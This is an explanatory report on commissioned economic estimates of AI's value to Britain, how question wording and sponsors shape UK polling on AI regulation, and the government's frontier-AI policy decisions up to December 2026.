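A large estimate benefits a technology company by making its products look important and delay look expensive. City AM's article *Microsoft chief* reported that, after the Microsoft report came out, a Microsoft vice president used the cost of slow progress to argue for changes to planning and power supply. Microsoft also cited the report in its recommendations for the next government.

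Public First publishes its methods and sources, and it also published full polling tables for its Google work. According to the 2023 report, Google supplied no additional data, "nor does it endorse any estimates made in the report". But in the same report, Google's UK managing director effectively endorses the £400 billion figure, calling it "an untapped potential that can benefit everyone across the UK".

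Google's influence on the method is clearest in the estimate for its existing products. To value search advertising, Public First multiplied what businesses spend by eight. The calculation assumes that each £1 spent on adverts brings in £2, that businesses receive five free clicks for every paid one, and that a free click is worth 70% as much:

2 + (0.7 × 5 × 2) − 1 = 8

The 70% is Google's own estimate. Public First was still using the multiplier in its *Hong Kong Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (2026), which described it as "based on Google's methodology". The calculation also makes no deduction for customers whom businesses would have reached through another search engine or other advertising.

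A report can favour the client even when the modelling is honest, so none of this shows that Public First invents numbers for its clients. The client can choose which question to ask, and the economist can choose the optimistic end of a wide range of estimates. Critics can find such choices only if the firm publishes all its assumptions.

The argument over commissioned modelling is more detailed on copyright. Copyright Agency's *New UK report finds tech companies' economic modelling defective* (2026) summarises a critique of three reports, all by supporters of letting AI companies train on copyrighted work without permission. According to the critique, the reports treated copyright as the main constraint on AI growth and ignored the effect on creative industries. Public First had published a report in favour of text and data mining, the legal term for this kind of copying, in February 2026,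 according to its *Technology, Media & Telecoms*. It is unclear whether this was one of the three. The Copyright Agency also has an interest, because it represents rights holders.

### The costs that the estimates leave out

The largest omission is the possible loss of jobs and businesses, which is also what worries the public most. IET's *AI could boost the British economy by £400bn by 2030, Google says* pointed out that the Google estimate did not account for it. When AI frees an hour of a worker's time, the method counts that hour as extra output. But if the employer cuts the worker's hours and the worker finds no other job, the economy produces no more than before.

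In the Microsoft report, Public First called fears of unemployment overstated because AI could automate most tasks in fewer than 4% of occupations. But an employer can reduce staff without automating most of an occupation. If AI saves a team of ten a fifth of its time, eight people can do the same work. In the King's College London study, 22% of employers had already made roles redundant or reduced hiring because of AI, though 86% also reported higher productivity.

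The headline totals also do not subtract what firms must spend on software, training and reorganisation. Public First made part of that adjustment in its Hong Kong work, where it subtracted projected AI spending from the benefits to calculate a return on investment. The published methods for the £400 billion and £550 billion totals describe no such step, nor any deduction for AI mistakes, fraud or data centres' energy use.

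Even a correct total would not show who receives the money. In the King's College London study, 65% of the public expected AI's benefits to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7% expected them to be shared fairly among everyone.

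## What Wolf and others conclude for British AI policy

Wolf does not appear to have published an argument for or against regulating AI in articles, podcasts or evidence to Parliament. Her commentary is about voters and government in general. Public First's conclusions about AI come from the people who wrote its surveys. The debate over what British opinion means for policy is mostly between other organisations, some of which want faster adoption of AI, while others want binding rules that Britain still does not have.

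### Wolf on voters who distrust politics

Only one item in the Spectator's archive of Wolf's articles and podcasts is about technology. It is a podcast episode from the pandemic, sponsored by Amazon's cloud business, in which she and a government minister discussed the potential and pitfalls of cloud computing. She also wrote the foreword to *AI Works*, but that report was about getting workers to use AI.

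Wolf has said much more about British politics in general. In May 2025, days after Reform UK made gains in the local elections, she argued on another Spectator podcast that nobody should have been shocked by the result. According to the magazine's summary, Reform's support came from the same "anti-political silent majority" that had surprised commentators over Brexit and again at the 2019 election.

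Wolf returned to the subject on 23 June 2026, ten years after the Brexit referendum, in *How do we stop Britain's decline?* She argued that Andy Burnham and Reform both appealed to people who wanted life to feel as it had a couple of decades earlier. She based this on focus groups and a report for the Prosperity Alliance, a coalition of company chairs and civic leaders. Someone turning 30 in 2026 earned 7% less in real terms than a 30-year-old had 20 years before, while a pensioner's income was 6% higher.

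Wolf blamed politicians more than voters. She described many conversations in which people agreed that the triple lock, the guarantee of generous annual rises in the state pension, was a problem and then defended it in public. She included herself in this criticism because she had written election pledges that she didn't think the next generation could afford. She argued that voters don't know how serious the problem is because nobody has made the case to them, and that leaders need years to make it. She cited Thatcher, Blair and Cameron as evidence that this can work, but named no leader who tried it and lost.

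Her examples were pensions, the NHS, housing and infrastructure. She did not mention AI, and her views on how to regulate it cannot be inferred from the article.

### What the survey's authors conclude

In the 2024 survey report, Jonathan Dupont, Vinous Ali, Amy Price, Seb Wride and Denise Baron advise most firmly that organisations introducing AI should give people a choice about where and how it is used. They call this choice "essential to maintain support", and base the advice largely on the questions about medical diagnosis. They do not recommend a particular law or say whether Britain needs a new regulator.

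Wolf and others think people's support for regulation is instinctive. After respondents split almost evenly on the forced-choice question, the pollsters showed them arguments for each side. Respondents found both sides' arguments about equally persuasive, so many probably had no settled view and a good campaign could have moved them in either direction.

Respondents also explained their choice in their own words. Those who wanted Britain at the frontier mostly cited the danger of other countries getting ahead. Those who preferred responsible development gave a wider range of reasons, from mistakes made in haste to risks that nobody yet understands. These comments are only illustrations. One respondent wrote that the United States needs to be "the #1 leader in AI", so that comment may well have come from the American survey that the firm ran at the same time.

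### The argument that adoption depends on acceptance

Ayesha Bhatti, a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, wrote the foreword to the 2024 report. She argued that widespread use of AI and political support for "forward-thinking AI policies" both depend on public acceptance, so government and industry should address people's concerns. She also noted the split in responses to the forced-choice question and said that the UK would have to decide which path to take, but she did not recommend one.

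Bhatti overstated the public's optimism about AI. She wrote that a majority of adults were optimistic about its impact, but the 53% in the survey were optimistic about technology in general. Only 39% expected AI to benefit society. ITIF's press release similarly opened with the finding that Britons were "more likely than not" to expect improvements from AI.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that favours rapid adoption, also argues for building trust, but cites more pessimistic polling. In its 2025 poll with Ipsos, reported in *What the UK Thinks About AI*, 39% of adults saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity.

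People do use tools that worry them. In October 2026 YouGov published a summary of its polling headlined *Britons are concerned about AI – but half still use it every week*. The concerns were especially about privacy and trust. Public First had earlier found that the share of people who had used ChatGPT several times rose from 19% to 43% between 2023 and 2024, even as negative feelings about AI became more common.

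Bhatti's argument is therefore stronger for systems people do not choose, such as diagnostic software in a hospital. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it, but a patient who objects to a hospital's system has to complain, refuse treatment or put up with it.

### The argument that the public already wants binding rules

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published a survey of 3,513 UK residents in March 2025. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey, in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In the new survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a product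 judged to pose a risk of serious harm.

Octavia Field Reid, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the government's failure to legislate was in "direct contrast" to public concerns and could cause a backlash that slowed adoption. Like Bhatti, she thinks AI needs public trust, but she considers legislation necessary to earn it, while Bhatti leaves open how ministers should respond. In December 2025 Imogen Parker, also of the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued in an article for Global Government Forum that AI products should be "safe before sale".

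ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, commissioned YouGov to interview 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 74% of respondents supported giving the AI Safety Institute the powers of a regulator, 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced models and 71% supported a licensing regime. Fewer, 60%, supported prohibiting AI that is smarter than humans.

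In December 2025 YouGov also collected the data for Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, which concludes that the public "overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI". Its researchers asked people to choose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues, including independent oversight, copyright and child safety. Asking people to make these choices is closer to Public First's approach than a simple approval question, though few people would choose economic growth over children's safety.

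### How wording and sponsors affect the results

| Poll | What the pollster asked about | Cost mentioned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dupont and colleagues, with the Center for Data Innovation, 2024 | A choice between the frontier and responsible development | Slower progress, with countries like China taking the lead | 43% responsible, 39% frontier |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | Making the AI Safety Institute a regulator | None reported | 74% support |
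| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, published March 2025 | Whether laws would make people more comfortable | None reported | 72% yes |
| Poll described by Global Government Forum, late 2025 | Making companies prove that products are safe before release | Slower progress | 89% agree |

Bhatti says that opinion divides once regulation has a downside, which is true of the downside Public First chose. Given the 89%, the kind of downside seems to matter too, even allowing for the easier question format. People may accept waiting for a product and still dislike the thought of China overtaking Britain.

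The Ada Lovelace Institute's 72% measures reassurance, and someone can say that a law would make them more comfortable without caring much whether Parliament passes one. The 88% result has a different weakness, because the question assumed that somebody had already judged the product to be a serious risk. Few people are likely to want regulators to be powerless at that point.

ControlAI's figures show how much support for a policy can depend on its description. A "safety regime for AI development" had 87% support, 27 points more than the ban on smarter-than-human AI, although a serious safety regime might well involve such a ban. ControlAI's summary also paraphrases the questions, which makes it hard to judge how neutral they were.

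The answer options may explain some of the differences between polling firms. In ControlAI's poll, 76% supported monitoring large computing clusters, while 63% of Public First's respondents wanted the government to track data centres and advanced chips now. Some of those who told Public First they were open to tracking them later would presumably have chosen "support" if that had been the nearest option.

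Sponsors influence polls mostly by choosing what to ask. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body, commissioned Freshwater Strategy to poll voters on AI and copyright. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports the conclusion that Britain could reform copyright to help AI developers and keep voters' support. ControlAI asked about superintelligence and found support for restricting it. Both polls may be accurate, since the same person can want looser copyright rules and a ban on superintelligence.

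Polls find support for regulation in general regardless of who paid for them. Public First's 2023 poll, which had no named client, found a majority for a new agency. *Fear outweighs optimism as Britons brace for AI-driven job disruption* (Horton, 2026) reports that a King's College London study also found strong support for tighter regulation. Sponsorship is more likely to have affected the size of the majorities and the choice of policies to ask about than whether a majority existed.

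YouGov's own polling has no outside sponsor, but its published headlines from autumn 2026 are more about public mood than about law. YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* in September, during a week of prominent warnings about the technology, so it may have recorded a temporary peak in worry. In early October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants.

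Such polls cannot settle the argument about legislation, because people who give the same answer may want different policies. On 25 September, for example, YouGov asked how much confidence people had in AI companies to control their models and stop them being used to hack confidential data. Someone with no confidence at all might want a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous models or simply better security.

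Opinion on a more specific proposal, a tax on AI, differed by party. Earlier in 2026, YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* reported that 47% would support the tax and 20% would oppose it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election, but Reform voters were split 34% to 31%.

### Whether AI moves votes

A voter can favour strict AI rules and still choose a party because of the cost of living. The polls above measure which policies people prefer and how worried they are, but not where AI ranks among the issues that decide their vote. One of Public First's 2024 respondents, a 55-year-old woman who preferred responsible development, explained, "I think the country has more important issues at the moment."

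AI has become more prominent since then. Diffusion.Au says opinions about it are "increasingly shaping how people vote". Oli Ritchie, a Labour supporter who wants a regulator for the most powerful models, is more cautious. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), he wrote that AI was "not yet leading the doorstep conversation", though he expects it to be a defining issue there by 2029. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (April 2026) described AI as a more prominent political issue in the United States than in Britain.

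Ritchie's best evidence is that people who voted Labour in 2024 but have since switched parties are more concerned about AI than those who stayed. This does not show that AI made them leave. People who are unhappy with the government may be gloomier about most things, and current Labour supporters are unusually familiar with AI. They were the heaviest users of AI assistants in a Freshwater Strategy poll reported in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact*. To show an effect on votes, a pollster would need to ask people, without prompting, which issues matter most to them, then follow them to see whether those who named AI changed parties.

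Ritchie also cites 78% support for government regulation in early 2025, 89% for an independent regulator that December and 85% for stronger laws in 2026. These figures come from different questions, so they do not form a trend. They suggest that a government would lose few votes by regulating AI, though not necessarily that it would win any.

### From the 2023 white paper to December 2026

The Conservative government's white paper of March 2023 left existing regulators to oversee the use of AI in their own fields with a light touch. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy that Ritchie co-wrote, describes how ministers set up the AI Safety Institute and held the first international summit on AI safety later that year. Ministers did not regulate the development of the most advanced models.

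Labour's 2024 manifesto promised to do that, with "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Keir Starmer's government did not deliver it. His AI Opportunities Action Plan, announced in January 2025, emphasised adoption and growth, and oversight of the leading developers still relied on voluntary commitments. Starmer resigned in June 2026 (Axios, *Britain's lost decade*, 2026), and Burnham succeeded him.

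In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government said a ban was not the right approach. Breese (2026) writes in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that a month later ministers were still struggling to agree how far new rules should go and which risks they should cover.

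In October the government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on the principle that humans always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

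Britain is not about to pass a law to slow the development of frontier AI. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that such a law would be "counterproductive" if Britain lost access to the newest models as a result. He added that no one country could pass such a law "in its own regard", since companies build the leading models in the United States and, some time later, in China (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*).

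Ritchie had already answered part of this argument. He wrote that a regulator need not block the models that Britain wants, and that being able to refuse one would give the country more bargaining power with the companies. He conceded that if a foreign model helped someone start a pandemic, a British ban on it would not keep the virus out. But a British ban could prevent some other harms. Britain could refuse a chatbot that is too easily drawn into sexual conversations with children, whatever the United States decided.

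Whether Reynolds or Ritchie is right depends largely on how AI companies would respond, which opinion polls cannot measure. A poll could show whether people would accept losing access to new models in return for a stricter law. Public First asked instead about losing the lead to China, and neither the Ada Lovelace Institute nor ControlAI reports asking about access.

### Public First's influence on policy

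None of the survey reports, ministerial statements or campaign articles discussed here attributes a government decision to Public First's AI polling. Reynolds acknowledged public demand for clear action on AI safety while explaining why the government would not pass the law, but he cited no poll in the remarks that Faisal quotes.

The dates do not suggest that the polling had much influence either. In March 2023, while most of Public First's respondents wanted a new agency, the government chose to rely on existing regulators. Labour's promise of binding regulation was closer to what respondents wanted, but Labour made it before Public First published its second survey in July 2024. When writing its manifesto, Labour had access to the 2023 results and to other polls with similar findings.
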